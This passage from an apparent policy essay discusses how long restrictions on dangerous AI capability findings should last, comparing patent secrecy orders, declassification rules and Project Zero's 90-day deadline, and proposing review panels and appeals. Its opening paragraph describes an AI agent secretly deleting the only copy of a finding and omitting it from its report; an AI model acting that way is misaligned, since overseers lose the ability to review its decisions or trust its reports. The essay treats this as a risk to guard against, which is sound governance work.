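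An agent deleting the only copy of a finding without telling anyone is worse than any human restriction described so far. Nobody can review the decision, appeal it or warn the people at risk, and the developer may conclude that its model can't do something it has just done. Developers can prevent much of this by storing agents' work where the agents can't erase it. They should also give an agent a private way to flag a dangerous result to the finding's owner, so that it doesn't have to choose between exposing the result in a report and leaving it out. Someone should compare a sample of reports with the stored work to see what the agents omitted.

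### How older restrictions end

Most of the older systems have a rule for ending restrictions, but the rules differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| System | Usual time limit | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution statements B to E | None | The restriction continues |
| Controlled unclassified information | A date or event chosen by the agency | The marking should lapse at that date or event |
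| Classified documents | A chosen date, normally within 10 years and at most 25 | The information becomes declassified on the date |
| Historically valuable classified records | 25 years | The records become declassified unless an exemption applies |
| Nuclear restricted data | None | The restriction continues |
| Secrecy orders on patents | One year, renewable | The order lapses |
| Software flaws found by Google's Project Zero | 90 days | Project Zero publishes the details |

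A renewable time limit can become a formality. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials must renew a patent secrecy order every year, yet the Federation of American Scientists has counted more than 5,000 orders in force at a time, and the Patent Office lifts only a small share of them each year. Some may cover inventions that are still dangerous, but renewing an order is also safer for the official than letting it lapse.

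Automatic declassification after 25 years shifts the work to people who want to keep the secret. They have to find the record and claim an exemption, such as the one for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Twenty-five years is far too long for AI, but requesters can ask an agency to review a particular document sooner and appeal a refusal to a panel of officials from several agencies. That panel has released at least some additional material in most cases it has decided, which suggests that the agency holding a secret is not the best judge of whether to keep it.

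Software security works on a timescale closer to AI's. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw after reporting it. If the company fixes it in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix; otherwise it publishes without waiting for one. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. Project Zero reported in 2022 that companies had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) it sent them under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Other causes may have contributed, but the deadline gives even a reluctant company a reason to hurry.

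Threatening to publish a finding only makes sense if somebody can fix the problem. A software company can repair its code, and an AI developer can often block a jailbreak on a model it hosts. Nobody can patch human biology or recall an open-weight model, so publishing a pathogen recipe after 90 days would endanger the public because of a delay it could not prevent.

The 12-month limit that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for model vulnerabilities is a reasonable last resort if repairs are difficult. As a normal deadline, it would be four times as long as the one software companies get, and a developer's next model may have replaced the vulnerable one by then. In the meantime, the Forum lets evaluators tell trusted networks that a model can be exploited, provided they don't reveal which model or how.

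### How long an AI restriction stays useful

The most useful basis for timing a restriction on a capability finding is how long it will take until people outside the leading companies have a model with the same capability. Open-weight models matter most, because anyone can run them without a company's safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. A source in Geo News mentioned estimates that put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, though some Chinese models are not open-weight. An overall score can also hide a larger gap in one subject. A laboratory that removes dangerous biology from its training data might match a rival's overall score long before it matches the rival's ability to help a poisoner.

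Suppose that a developer discovers a capability two months before it releases the model, and that open-weight models catch up three months after the release. Outsiders could then reproduce the finding after

2 + 3 = 5 months

If open-weight models took nine months to catch up, the figure would be 11 months. A 12-month restriction on the claim would last seven months too long in the first case and one month too long in the second. Outsiders might find the capability even sooner by testing the released model, unless its safeguards hide it.

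This clock applies to the claim and the score, but an elicitation method may need to stay restricted for longer. While only one company has the model, that company can block a dangerous prompting technique. Once an open-weight model has the same underlying ability, the technique may work on copies that nobody can fix, and publishing it could do more harm than before. The developer should therefore test the technique on the open-weight model before lifting the restriction.

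For the invented uplift study, the review dates might look like this:

| Part | When to review it | What would justify wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and score, if withheld | After 90 days, or sooner if an open-weight model does as well | Outsiders can measure the same ability, or defenders have had time to prepare |
| Jailbreak | When the developer fixes it, and after 90 days at the latest | The fix works, and other affected developers have made theirs |
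| Elicitation method | Every 90 days | Others have published it, or it adds little on any model people can obtain |
| Threat model | Every six months | The attack route has become public or defenders have closed it |
| Task set and marking scheme | Every year | The developer has retired the test, and experts find nothing hazardous in it |
| Harmful transcripts | Every year | Usually nothing, so the question is whether to delete them |

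Repeating a 60-person study every 90 days would cost too much. The developer could instead run a cheaper automated test on each leading open-weight model and repeat the full study only when one scores close to the original model.

### Who should review a restriction and who may appeal

The person who imposed the restriction should explain it at the review but not make the decision. A panel of three would be enough for most findings: a safety specialist from another part of the company, an outside expert in the subject, and someone who represents the defenders. If the finding concerned attacks on water utilities, the third member could be a utility engineer. All three would need to see the restricted part, which adds to the risk of a leak. The developer should therefore choose them before the first finding arrives and have them read the material on its premises.

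If a government agency asked for the restriction, it should put the request and its reasons in writing. The panel could include an official from a body whose main job is defence, such as the US standards agency for a cryptography finding, and an outsider with the necessary clearance. The NSA could argue its case to the panel but would not help decide it. This first review should have a deadline, so that if the agency had not given a reason within 30 days, the company could treat the finding like any other.

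Several groups have good reason to appeal. The researchers who made the discovery may think the developer is hiding it for commercial reasons. A reader the developer turned away may need the details to repeat the test, and an outside evaluator may object to a redaction. People responsible for a threatened system also need a right of appeal, but they can use it only if they know a restricted finding exists. A public log of each finding's general subject, the reason for the restriction and the review date would usually give them enough information. For a few findings, even the subject would be an attention hazard, and the developer could give that entry to a regulator instead.

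Appeals should go to a body shared by several developers, partly so that no company picks the judges of its own decisions. The body that checks readers' identities could also hear appeals. Ten working days is a reasonable target for a ruling, since many restrictions would end before a 180-day review finished.

If a review date passes with no decision, the part should move one tier wider, as Statement F documents do when the controlling office doesn't answer. A private jailbreak, for example, would go to the trusted network rather than straight onto the internet. Task sets, harmful transcripts and the most severe threat models should be exceptions, because a missed review doesn't justify releasing instructions for causing harm. If the review date for one of these is missed, the regulator or the shared body should set a new one and ask the company why it didn't act.

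The company could extend any restriction, but each extension should require a new written reason and the signature of someone more senior than the previous signer. This makes each renewal slightly harder, whereas a patent secrecy order gets no harder to renew, even after thirty years. A developer whose marking scheme really is dangerous could easily write the reason again.
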